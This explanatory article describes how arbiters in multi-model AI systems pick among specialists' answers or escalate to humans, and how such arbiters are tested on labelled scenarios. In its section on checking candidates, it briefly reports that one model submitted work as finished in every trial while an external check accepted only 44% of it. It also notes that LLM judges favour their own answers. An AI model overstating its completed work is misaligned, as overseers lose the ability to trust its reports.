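# Arbiters that choose between AI specialists or escalate to a human, and how to test them on labelled scenarios

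## What does an arbiter do?

An arbiter is the part of an AI system that takes several models' answers to the same case and either picks one or passes the case to a person. Systems with an arbiter run several models, usually because each model is wrong fairly often but the models are not all wrong on the same cases.

In machine maintenance, for example, a sensor records the vibration of a bearing in a motor turning at 1,796 revolutions per minute. The bearing has balls rolling between two steel rings. At this speed, the balls knock about 107 times a second if the outer ring is damaged and about 162 times if the inner ring is. The recording has a sharp peak near 108 times a second, which points to the outer ring. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave recordings like this one to large language models (LLMs), together with a conventional classifier's diagnosis. If the classifier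 names the outer ring and the LLM names the inner one, a third component, the arbiter, can accept either diagnosis or call an engineer.

An arbiter can reject a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one. Kim's main test used a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. In this study, the LLM gave its own diagnosis, then read the classifier's in a later call and gave the final one. It could not escalate to an engineer. In one stored run, the classifier correctly diagnosed fault 1, but the LLM diagnosed fault 6 and kept that as the final answer. In another, the LLM correctly diagnosed the plant as normal, but switched to fault 15 after reading the classifier's diagnosis.

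### Terms

A *specialist* is any model or program that produces its own answer to a case, called a *candidate answer*, which may be wrong. Kim's classifier and the LLM in its first job are both specialists. The *arbiter* receives the candidate answers and applies an *arbitration policy*, a rule that engineers write or that the system learns from past cases. *Escalation* means passing the case to a human instead of acting on any candidate answer.

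Some arbiters can only choose among existing answers, while others can also propose new ones. *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a drug acts on cells from microscope images. Its arbiter is an LLM that has no tools and cannot gather evidence. It can choose only among candidates that earlier components have recorded with supporting evidence. A fixed program then checks the choice and, if the check fails, uses the best eligible candidate instead. *Debate, Not Voting* (Chauvin and Jager, 2026) describes a group of LLM agents that arbitrate between three programs, each of which converts printed drawings of molecules into machine-readable text. The agents may propose a structure that none of the programs produced. This makes the system partly an arbiter and partly another specialist, which matters when estimating the best performance it could achieve.

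A *scenario* is a stored case consisting of the recorded inputs and the correct answer or action, which may be "call a human". A *labelled scenario library* is a collection of these. *Replay* means running an arbiter on the stored inputs and the stored candidate answers. Because the specialists do not run again, two arbitration policies receive identical material, and a difference in their scores cannot come from the specialists. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses this method to compare several selection rules on 192,000 stored responses from 20 model configurations to 120 mathematics questions. Replay does not remove the arbiter's own noise, though. A hosted LLM can return a different answer to the same prompt even at its most deterministic setting, so Kim sent every first prompt twice, unchanged.

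### Choosing before and after the answers exist

A *router* also chooses among models, but before any of them has answered. It has the question and may have some facts about the models, such as price or subject strengths. An arbiter has all of that plus the candidate answers, so it can check whether they agree, how confident each specialist was, and whether an answer contradicts the evidence. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) likewise separates pre-generation from post-generation decisions, and the survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) separates combining models before inference from combining them after it.

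*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) shows how a router's best possible accuracy depends on what it knows. The best possible router always picks the model most likely to be right given that information, so its accuracy is the average of that model's probability of being right over all cases. The same reasoning applies to arbiters. Seeing the candidate answers can never lower this maximum accuracy, because an arbiter can ignore them, and it raises the maximum whenever the answers change which model is most likely to be right.

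A real chooser may perform well below a perfect one. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small language models on four benchmarks, and their best router closed only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect chooser. On school science questions, the best single model scored 87.3%, the best router 88.7%, and a checker that read all the candidate answers 89.3%, while a perfect chooser would have scored 97.0%. Reading the answers helped a little there, but the checker failed on other benchmarks, so more information is useful only if the arbiter can tell a good answer from a bad one.

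An arbiter needs every specialist to run on every case. With eight models, that means eight calls plus the arbiter's own, where a router needs only one. Chauvin and Jager judge the expense of their agents reasonable for a one-off extraction of molecules from documents, but not for interactive use. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) gives a test for a related design, the cascade, which runs one model and then decides whether to run another. Waiting for an answer is worthwhile only if the estimate of quality after seeing it is much more accurate than the estimate before. The test seems to apply equally to arbiters. If the candidate answers reveal little about which specialist is right, a router does the same job with fewer calls.

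### Four situations

With several specialists and one correct answer, a case falls into one of four situations.

| Situation | What the candidate answers look like | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| All specialists right | Agreement | Accept the shared answer |
| Some right, some wrong | Disagreement | Pick a right one |
| None right, different wrong answers | Disagreement | Escalate |
| None right, same wrong answer | Agreement | Escalate |

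The difficulty is in the middle column. The arbiter can see whether the specialists agree, but agreement and disagreement can each arise in two situations that call for different actions, and only someone with the answer key can tell which situation it is. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, sorted test cases by the number of correct candidates and noted that a deployed system cannot do this. Checking for agreement also takes some care, because two specialists can write the same answer differently. Chauvin and Jager convert every molecule to a standard spelling before comparing.

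Kim's chemical-plant test shows how often each situation arises. It paired one classifier with seven LLMs on 150 runs, giving 1,050 pairs of diagnoses. Both diagnoses were right in 580 pairs, only the classifier's in 295, only the LLM's in 99, and neither in 76. An arbiter with only these totals to go on should side with the classifier whenever the two differ. It would then be right in about three quarters of the 394 pairs with exactly one right diagnosis, but wrong in the 99 where only the LLM was right. To do better, it needs evidence in each case about which diagnosis to trust.

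When all specialists are right, the arbiter can't improve the answer but can still replace it with a wrong one. In Kim's test, the final answer was wrong in 9 of the 580 pairs where both sources had been right. Chauvin and Jager don't let their agents overturn a structure that all three programs agree on, because in development such changes made results worse and never corrected a wrong answer.

When every candidate answer is wrong, an arbiter can't succeed by picking one. The obvious response is to escalate to a human, and if none is available, a fresh attempt may be the next best option. Farmanfarmaian showed a small LLM four wrong solutions to each of 55 competition mathematics problems. It answered correctly 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when it attempted the same problems without seeing any solutions. With only one model and 55 problems, the size of the difference is uncertain,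 but seeing wrong solutions clearly hurt the model's accuracy.

The worst case is when all the specialists give the same wrong answer, because the arbiter then sees no disagreement that would prompt it to escalate. This is not rare. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four LLMs answered yes-or-no questions about 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items. Any two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must match, but models also tend to share wrong answers when there are more options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares agreement with chance. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, models that erred at random would choose the same wrong option a third of the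 time, but one pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time.

Better specialists may not solve this problem. The same study found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong, as do models from the same developer. To catch a shared error, an arbiter needs to compare the candidates with something other than each other. Chauvin and Jager's system redraws the agreed structure and compares the drawing with the original image. Many tasks have no equally convenient way to reconstruct the input from an answer.

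### Two reference points

To judge an arbiter one needs to know what the specialists could do without it and what a perfect arbiter could do with them. The *best single specialist* is the one with the highest accuracy over all cases, used alone. The *selector oracle* is an imaginary arbiter that is right whenever at least one candidate answer is right. Five cases are enough to show both:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Accuracy |
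|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| Specialist B | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 40% |
| Selector oracle | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |

Specialist A is the best single specialist. The difference between the oracle's accuracy and A's, here 20 points, is the *oracle gap*. It comes entirely from case 4. In general, Shihab and colleagues show, the gap equals the share of cases in which the best single specialist is wrong and another one is right. In Kim's figures, the classifier alone scored 83.3% and the oracle 92.8%, a gap of 9.4 points, which matches the 99 pairs out of 1,050 that only the LLM got right. The best of the three molecule readers scored 46.0% and the oracle 60.8%.

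The gap shows that correct answers are present among the candidates, but the poor results of the routers above suggest that an arbiter may not be able to find them. The oracle's score is also not an upper limit for a system that writes new answers. Chauvin and Jager's agents, running on the stronger of two LLMs, produced the correct structure for 76 of 1,000 molecules that all three readers had got wrong. The oracle never escalates, so that half of the arbiter's work needs separate measures.

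The choice of baseline can change whether a system looks useful. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) prove that choosing among agents is worthwhile only if they differ in performance or cost, and they measure the benefit against picking an agent at random. By that measure, a chooser looks useful even when one agent is best at every type of task. But a chooser that goes by type of task would always select that agent, so it gains nothing over using the best single specialist. An arbiter that looks at individual cases may still gain something, since the 99 pairs existed even though Kim's classifier was at least as accurate as every LLM.

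### Origins in Rice and Chow

An arbiter's two options, selecting and declining, have separate histories. Selection goes back to the computer scientist John Rice, who asked in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Purdue University technical report, 1975; published 1976) how to match each instance of a problem to the algorithm that will handle it best. A standard application is choosing among programs that test whether a logical formula can be true. The chooser looks at features of the formula that are quick to compute, such as its length, and predicts which program will finish first. Running all the programs to find out would be pointless, because the problem would then already be solved. An arbiter does run all the specialists first, which makes sense when the goal is correctness, because a specialist that has finished may still be wrong.

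Research on declining to answer goes back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case instead of labelling it, and relates the rate of rejections to the rate of errors. The rule accepts the most probable label only if its probability clears a threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection is penalised a fifth as heavily as an error, so the threshold is 80%. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject: ambiguity, where several labels fit the case, and novelty, where the case is unlike the training data. Disagreement among specialists is a natural sign of ambiguity but a less reliable sign of novelty, because specialists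 trained on similar data can all misread an unfamiliar case in the same way.

### Where arbiters are in use

Many of the documented examples are research systems, and they differ in what they do when no answer is good enough. *OptArgus* (2026) describes specialists that look for errors in mathematical models written by LLMs. Each submits its findings with supporting evidence, and the system abstains if no finding passes the checks. The molecule system, from the drug company Sanofi, always answers. With the stronger LLM, 999 of its 1,000 outputs were valid chemical structures but 38.1% were wrong, so nearly all its wrong answers were also valid structures and were hard to tell from correct ones. Chauvin and Jager advise against deploying it without human review or a reliable way to abstain.

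Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, recommends arbiters to its customers but uses the word in two senses. In *Multi Agent Collaboration with Strands*, the "Arbiter" is closer to a router: a supervisor that splits a request into tasks, assigns them to agents and orders new agents when no existing one will do. The sense relevant here appears in *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, a page of design guidance. It describes a component that stays idle during routine work and acts only when agents come into conflict. Its policies sit in a separate configuration store, so engineers can correct a bad rule without redeploying the arbiter. When decisions conflict, AWS recommends comparing confidence scores. Conflicts that the arbiter cannot resolve go to human review.

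Calling the arbiter only when agents disagree saves money, avoids a bottleneck, and keeps the arbiter from changing correct answers that the agents agree on. But if all the agents agree on a wrong answer, the arbiter never sees it and can't escalate it to a human. Comparing the agents' confidence scores works only if a score of 0.9 from one agent means about the same as 0.9 from another.

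## How does an arbiter pick one answer from several?

The simplest arbitration policies base the choice only on which specialist gave each answer, as a lookup table does. Others count or weigh the answers. The most computationally intensive use the content of the answers, for example by having models debate them.

### A fixed table by case type

The simplest arbitration policy is a table that names one trusted specialist for each type of case. To build it, engineers sort past cases with known answers into types, count how often each specialist was right on each type, and record the most accurate one. When the specialists disagree on a new case, the arbiter looks up the case's type and uses the answer from the specialist listed for it.

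The arbiter has to recognise a case's type without knowing the answer, and each row of the table needs enough past cases behind it. Ten are too few, because a specialist that is right 70% of the time will often get anywhere from five to nine of them right, so the table may easily name the wrong winner. Even with perfect counts, the table picks the same specialist for every case of one type, so it picks wrongly whenever only a usually weaker specialist is right. The advantage of a table is that anyone can read it and correct a row.

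### Voting

In voting, the arbiter groups matching answers and picks the one with the most votes. This requires no past cases, but it does require at least three specialists, because with two every disagreement is a tie. The answers must also be able to match, which rules out essays and repair plans unless the models instead vote for the candidate answer they prefer.

The classic argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). If voters choose between two options, each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, then the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. With three independent specialists that are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in another 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%.

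Without independence this can fail badly. Suppose that three specialists answer the same ten yes-or-no questions and each gets two wrong:

| How the errors overlap | A wrong on | B wrong on | C wrong on | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 100% |
| Completely | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 80% |
| In pairs | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 70% |

Every specialist scores 80% in every row. When the errors overlap in pairs, the vote scores lower than any specialist alone, even though at least one specialist answers each question correctly and a selector oracle would therefore score 100%.

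A formula from statistics roughly estimates how much information is lost when voters overlap. If the average correlation between voters is ρ, then *n* voters carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five voters count as about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand count as fewer than two.

### Shared errors

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. To make critical programs safer, some proposed having separate teams write the same program and letting a voter take the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the main assumption, that the versions would fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities worked separately from one specification and wrote 27 versions of a program that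 decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, far more often than independent failures would. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and several programmers got the same ones wrong.

Language models share more than those students did, including much of their training data and sometimes a developer. The 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier found that models chose the same wrong option far more often than they would by chance.

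Repeated runs of a single model overlap even more in their errors. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 2,450 medical questions. A single answer was right 39.88% of the time, and the majority of five separate answers was right 41.06%. Voting used about five times as many tokens, the units of text that LLM providers bill for. If the five answers had failed independently and the wrong ones had been scattered over several options, voting would have raised accuracy much more.

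Mixing models from different developers should help. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) analysed 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people read two models' answers and pick the better one. People declared a tie in 34.9% of comparisons between models of the same family, compared with 28.8% between models of different families. This is only indirect evidence, because a tie means the answers seemed equally good, not that both were wrong in the same way.

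Engineers with a labelled library can measure how much two specialists' errors overlap. They multiply the two error rates to get the share of cases that both would get wrong if their errors were independent, then compare it with the actual share. In Kim's figures, the classifier was wrong in 175 of 1,050 pairs and the LLMs in 371, so independent errors would produce about 62 joint failures. The actual number was 76. The excess is modest, perhaps because a conventional classifier works so differently from an LLM.

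### Confidence weighting

A plain vote counts every answer equally, however confident each specialist is. In a weighted vote, each specialist reports a probability *p* of being right. The arbiter converts each *p* into a weight, adds up the weights for each answer, and picks the answer with the largest total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that for independent specialists choosing between two answers, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

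Suppose one specialist gives an answer with 90% confidence and two others give the opposite answer with 70% each. The first answer gets a weight of 2.20, and the other gets 0.85 twice, or 1.69. The first answer wins, with a 62% chance of being right. But a fairly ordinary amount of overconfidence is enough to reverse the decision. If the first specialist is right only 80% of the time when it reports 90%, its weight should be 1.39 and the other two should win.

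Confidence weighting therefore needs *calibration*, meaning that a specialist's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Engineers can check this on past cases and replace each stated confidence with the observed frequency. Even then, the formula counts two specialists in full when they make the same mistakes, although together they are close to one source of evidence.

### A trained selector

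A trained selector predicts each specialist's chance of being right on a given case. Engineers train it on a labelled library of cases with stored candidate answers. For every case and specialist, they record whether the specialist was right, along with facts such as the type of case, how noisy the input is, each specialist's stated confidence, and which specialists agree. A statistical model, such as logistic regression, learns to predict from these facts whether the specialist will be right. On a new case, the arbiter computes a probability for each specialist and picks the highest. If all the probabilities are low, that is a reason to escalate.

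A trained selector can reproduce the simpler methods. If it is given only the case type, it learns a fixed table, and if it is given only the number of matching answers, it learns something close to a vote. With enough data, a trained selector can also learn that two specialists tend to fail together, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

Enough useful training data is hard to get, because a selector can learn which specialist to prefer only from cases where some were right and others wrong. That leaves 394 of Kim's 1,050 pairs, and the LLM was right in just 99 of them. To improve on always trusting the classifier, a selector has to find a recognisable group of disagreements in which the LLM is right more often than the classifier. If it found 40 such pairs and the LLM was right in 25 of them, switching to the LLM there would gain 25 pairs and lose 15, raising accuracy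 over all 1,050 by about one percentage point. With so few examples, a selector can easily mistake a coincidence for such a group. Its estimates also go out of date when a specialist is updated, because the new version makes different mistakes.

### A language-model judge

A judge is an LLM that reads the candidate answers, usually with the reasoning behind them, and ranks them or picks the best. It can work without training cases and can compare answers even when no two are worded the same. However, testing whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones requires labelled cases.

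Ji and colleagues ran the largest test here. In their main experiment, they stored many attempts at 16,278 benchmark questions, drew 81,390 fixed pools of eight candidates from those attempts, and applied several selection rules to the same pools.

| Selection rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One candidate at random | 42.53% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| The judge's top-ranked candidate | 69.04% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.82–70.95% |

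The weighted rule gives each candidate points based on its rank, then adds up the points for each answer. In a simplified version with eight candidates, the top candidate gets 8 points and the last gets 1. Suppose three candidates give the right answer and five give the same wrong one. A plain vote picks the wrong answer, five to three. If the judge ranks the three right ones at the top, the right answer wins with 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 points against 15. If the judge puts one bad candidate on top, another answer can still get more points, which may be why the combination did better than the judge alone.

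These accuracy figures would not carry over directly to an arbiter with different specialists. The candidates in each pool came from one model, and each prompt on a multiple-choice question asked the model to consider a different option, which spreads the answers out. That may be why voting gained 21 points over a single answer here but only about one point in the medical test. The comparison between rules is more reliable because every rule used the same candidates.

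### When judges fail

Ji and colleagues also measured how often the judge ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one from the same pool. On the questions where correct answers were rarest among the stored attempts, it did so less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Its reliability rose steeply as correct answers became more common, and reached half of its full improvement over guessing when about 15% of attempts were correct.

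The judge probably does worse on questions the model rarely solves because the model's wrong solutions to them look about as convincing as its right ones. The pattern remained when the researchers built pools that always held two correct candidates and six wrong ones, so the number of correct candidates doesn't fully explain it. It also appeared when a different model, Mimo v2.5, did the judging, so a model's failure to detect its own mistakes isn't the only cause.

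Taking the judge's top choice still beat voting by 6 points on questions where fewer than an eighth of the attempts were correct. A vote almost never picks an answer that rare, so even a poor judge can improve on it. On questions where more than five eighths of the attempts were correct, the judge did 3.2 points worse than the vote because it sometimes overturned a correct majority. This is a reason to leave clear majorities alone, provided the specialists don't share many errors.

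The judge's advantage also depends on the number of candidates. With two candidates, the judge beat the vote by 13.5 points, but with 14 or 16 there was no clear difference. Most arbiters choose between only a few specialists, which is where a judge can help most.

A judge that works well on one specialist's answers may not work as well on another's. Ji and colleagues had the same DeepSeek judge rank answers from Mimo with its optional reasoning switched on and off. The judge's average reliability was 0.849 in both cases, but it depended heavily on how common correct answers were when reasoning was on, and barely at all when it was off. Engineers should therefore test a judge on the outputs of the specialists it will judge, and look at the hard cases separately, because an average over all cases would hide this difference.

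LLM judges also have biases unrelated to correctness. Researchers have found that they favour answers in certain positions, longer answers, and answers from the judge model itself. An arbiter can reduce position bias by asking again with the order reversed, and can hide which specialist wrote each answer. A panel of different judges may help, but agreement between judges is easy to overrate. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of two graders who agree on 90% of items. If each passes 90% of items, they would agree on 82% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, is only about 0.44.

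### How good does the selection have to be?

Running more specialists is worthwhile only if the arbiter chooses well enough among them. Maryanskyy and colleagues derive a threshold. Take three accuracies: *mean* is the average over the specialists, which an arbiter would get by picking at random; *oracle* is the accuracy of a perfect selector; and *best* is the accuracy of the best single specialist. Selector quality, *s*, says how far an arbiter gets from random to perfect:

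*s* = (arbiter's accuracy − mean) / (oracle − mean)

Rearranged, this gives the arbiter's accuracy as mean + *s* × (oracle − mean). The arbiter breaks even when that equals the accuracy of the best specialist. Solving for *s* gives the threshold:

*s\** = (best − mean) / (oracle − mean)

If the best specialist scores 0.70, the mean is 0.60 and the oracle scores 0.85, then *s\** = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. The arbiter has to cover 40% of the distance from random to perfect choice to match the best specialist. It would score 0.75 at *s* = 0.6, a gain of five points, but only 0.65 at *s* = 0.2, which is worse than always using the best specialist.

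In Kim's chemical-plant figures, the classifier scored 83.3%, the LLMs 64.7% on average, and the oracle 92.8%. The mean of classifier and LLM is 74.0%, so the threshold is about 0.5. An arbiter that always took the classifier's diagnosis would score exactly at the threshold, so only the part of a score above it shows skill at telling cases apart.

The formula also shows how adding a weak specialist affects the system. Suppose one lowers the mean in the example above to 0.55. If it never supplies a right answer that the others lack, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If it raises the oracle to 0.90, the threshold rises only to 0.43 and a good arbiter has more to gain. But Ji and colleagues' results suggest that *s* may itself change with the candidates, so engineers can't measure it on one set of specialists and assume it holds for another.

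Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging to ethics to summarising. In each set-up, three models wrote answers and the system produced one final answer from them. Three LLM judges then compared that answer with one from Claude Opus alone. A win rate of 0.5 means the system did no better than Opus. In the set-ups with a judge panel, the same three judges had picked the final answer, so they were partly grading their own choices. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with three other judges. The last column uses two of them and leaves out the third, which rated nearly everything a tie.

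| Models | How the system combined answers | Original win rate | With independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Claude Haiku | Judge panel picks | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge panel picks | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judge panel picks | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | The three models vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
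| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | An LLM blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The order of the set-ups hardly changed, but the gaps between them shrank considerably. The advantage of three different models over three copies of Opus fell from 0.298 to 0.111. The advantage of picking over voting fell by two thirds, and its advantage over blending fell by about half. The paper describes this as a 53–67% drop in win rates, but those percentages match the drop in the gaps between set-ups. The main set-up's win rate fell by a quarter, from 0.810 to 0.611.

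The evidence still supports the findings that picking one answer from different models beat voting and blending, and that a judge gains nothing by choosing among three near-identical answers. The size of the benefit is much less certain. The original judges disagreed widely about the main set-up, with win rates from 0.595 to 0.958 and an average kappa of only 0.095. The highest win rate came from Claude Sonnet, which has the same developer as Opus. The team with Haiku did surprisingly well, but that comparison was not planned in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Because the tasks had no answer key, all these figures measure what LLM judges prefer, which may differ from what is correct.

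### Structured argument between specialists

A system can also let the specialists argue before a judge decides, but free discussion has a poor record. In the medical test by Ji and colleagues, five agents read each other's answers and revised their own before the judge chose one. This raised accuracy by 1.1 points over a plain vote but used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common first answer was wrong but a minority had the right one, the system still gave the popular wrong answer 73% of the time. In a separate test, forcing the agents through six rounds didn't consistently help. The agents seem to treat an answer's popularity as evidence that it is right, so discussion has the same weakness as voting.

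Structured argument tries to prevent this by making each specialist give reasons for and against a specific claim. Jin and Shin (2026), in *ARBITRA*, apply it to reports about cyberattacks. Their system has to list which techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, a report describes. It works in five steps:

1. Three LLM specialists read the report separately and propose techniques. One looks for exact quotations, one rules out similar techniques, and one reconstructs the sequence of the attack.
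2. The system accepts any technique that all three propose.
3. For each disputed technique, the specialists write arguments for and against the claim that it appears in the report. They can also attack each other's arguments.
4. Another LLM, the orchestrator, sorts these into supporting and attacking arguments and scores each from 0 to 1. The claim itself starts at 0.5.
5. A fixed formula works through the resulting graph from the outermost arguments to the claim. The system accepts the technique if the claim ends at 0.5 or higher.

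Suppose a claim has two supporting arguments with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 and one attack with a score of 0.6. The DF-QuAD formula combines the supports into 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9. Support exceeds attack by 0.3, so the claim's score moves 30% of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.65. If a specialist then rebuts the attack with a counterargument scored at 0.7, the attack shrinks to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the claim rises to 0.86. In a similar case from a real report, one specialist wrongly stated that there was no evidence of a certain technique. Another specialist attacked that statement, and the claim ended at 0.91.

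An analyst can see which argument decided the outcome, which is harder when a judge gives only a verdict. But an LLM still assigns the scores, so the formula can't correct the decision if the orchestrator gives a bad argument a high score. The system also accepts unanimous proposals without any argument, so it doesn't catch an error that all three specialists share.

On 31 test reports, ARBITRA scored 0.649 on F1, a measure that combines the share of listed techniques that are right with the share of true techniques that the system finds. GPT-5.5, reading each report once, scored 0.411. Much of that difference comes from training the specialists on similar reports, since a single specialist trained only to give answers scored 0.577. Jin and Shin tested the argument step by replacing it with one LLM call per disputed technique. With specialists trained to give reasons, argument scored 0.649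 and the best single call scored 0.573. With untrained specialists, the single call was slightly ahead, at 0.337 against 0.327. On a second set of reports, with many labels absent from the training data, GPT-5.5 scored 0.603 and ARBITRA 0.516. So the argument graph is useful when the specialists can argue well about the material, and otherwise a single judge does about as well at lower cost.

Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, describe CAMP, which gives the final decision to one agent modelled on a hospital's attending physician, the doctor in charge of a patient. This agent, an LLM, reads the patient's notes and first accepts or rejects each candidate diagnosis itself. It then appoints three specialists to suit the case, such as a neurologist, and tells each what to focus on. They are copies of the same LLM with different instructions. For each diagnosis, every specialist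 votes to keep it, refuse it or stay neutral, and adds a quotation from the notes, a confidence score and a reason. What happens next depends on the votes:

- If at least two specialists vote the same way and none votes the opposite way, the system follows them.
- If most are neutral and nobody disagrees, it uses the attending agent's first judgment.
- If at least one votes to keep and another to refuse, the attending agent reads all the reasons and decides.

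A specialist can vote neutral instead of guessing outside its field, which keeps such guesses out of the count. The final step allows a minority to win. In one case, two specialists rejected mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because there was no fever or abscess, while the third pointed to local redness and swelling. The attending agent correctly sided with the third, reasoning that fever and abscesses appear at a later stage of the disease.

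On 2,000 hospital cases, CAMP beat a single agent with all four LLMs tested. With Llama-3.1-70B it scored 87.5 on an averaged F1 scale of 0 to 100, against 78.7 for a single agent and 85.8 for a majority vote. The researchers tried majority voting with two other models, and both times it scored below a single agent. CAMP's lead over a single agent shrank to 1.4 points with GPT-5.4, the strongest model, and with Gemma-3-27B two rival methods scored slightly higher than CAMP. Lu and colleagues illustrate the attending agent's decisions with cases like the mastitis one. These cases show that overruling a majority can be right, but an engineer would also need to know how often the attending agent is wrong to do so.

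### Checking a candidate against the input

All the methods so far rely on some model's opinion. A check against the input instead compares what the input should look like if a candidate were right with what it does look like. In the bearing example from the start, the recording has its peak where outer-ring damage would put it, so the arbiter can reject "inner ring" however many specialists propose it. Chauvin and Jager's system applies the same principle by redrawing a molecule from the candidate answer. Only this type of method can expose a wrong answer that all the specialists and the judge agree on.

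An arbiter needs a reliable way to check an answer against something observable. In programming, one can run the code. In a test Jarmak reports, one model submitted finished work in every trial, but an external check accepted only 44% of it. When there is nothing to run, a system can at least require evidence. ARBITRA's quotation specialist has to support each technique with an exact phrase from the report, and a simple program could confirm that the phrase is there.

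Passing such a check doesn't prove that an answer is right. When Jin and Shin inserted sentences from unrelated reports into their test documents, the share of the quotation specialist's answers that were right fell from 60.5% to 50.2%, because the inserted text contained genuine descriptions of attacks by someone else that had nothing to do with the incident. A check can also reject or miss a true answer when the evidence is indirect. When the researchers reworded the reports to avoid telltale terms, the full system found 54.5% of the true techniques, down from 63.5%.

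### Judging where no answer key exists

For some choices, such as which research project to fund, nothing in the input can settle which candidate is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether LLMs can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored proposals that an LLM had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale, and that proposal counts as the right answer.

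Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the uncertainty is about 10 points either way, so only Fable 5 could be distinguished from guessing, and only barely.

Baig and colleagues traced part of the failure to known judge biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although their instructions, like the researchers', said not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on 18 affected pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues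 think future models could close the gap with the researchers. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting, but did not consistently help the other models.

The human standard has weaknesses too. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to unusually clear cases. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test measures whether a judge can predict experts' quick preferences, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to good research.

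A related study, *rTaste* (2026), avoids that problem by running the proposed experiments. It had LLM agents propose inexpensive experiments based on new papers, predict the results, and choose among their own proposals. The agents were worse at judging their proposals than at producing them.

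## Does a system with an arbiter beat its best specialist?

Only some systems with an arbiter beat their best specialist. In one study, an LLM that read a classifier's diagnoses scored about 6 points below the classifier alone. In another, a group of LLM agents scored about 16 points above the best of the three programs they arbitrated between. Both systems had a sizeable oracle gap, so the first didn't fail for lack of right answers among the candidates.

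### A chemical plant: worse than the classifier

Kim fixed the procedure for the chemical-plant test before running it. The 150 simulated runs included 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. Each LLM saw a numerical summary of 52 process variables and a definition of each fault. Its final call repeated all of this and added one line with the classifier's diagnosis. These are the averages over seven LLMs:

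| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLM alone | 64.67% |
| LLM after reading the classifier's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Classifier alone | 83.33% |
| Selector oracle | 92.76% |

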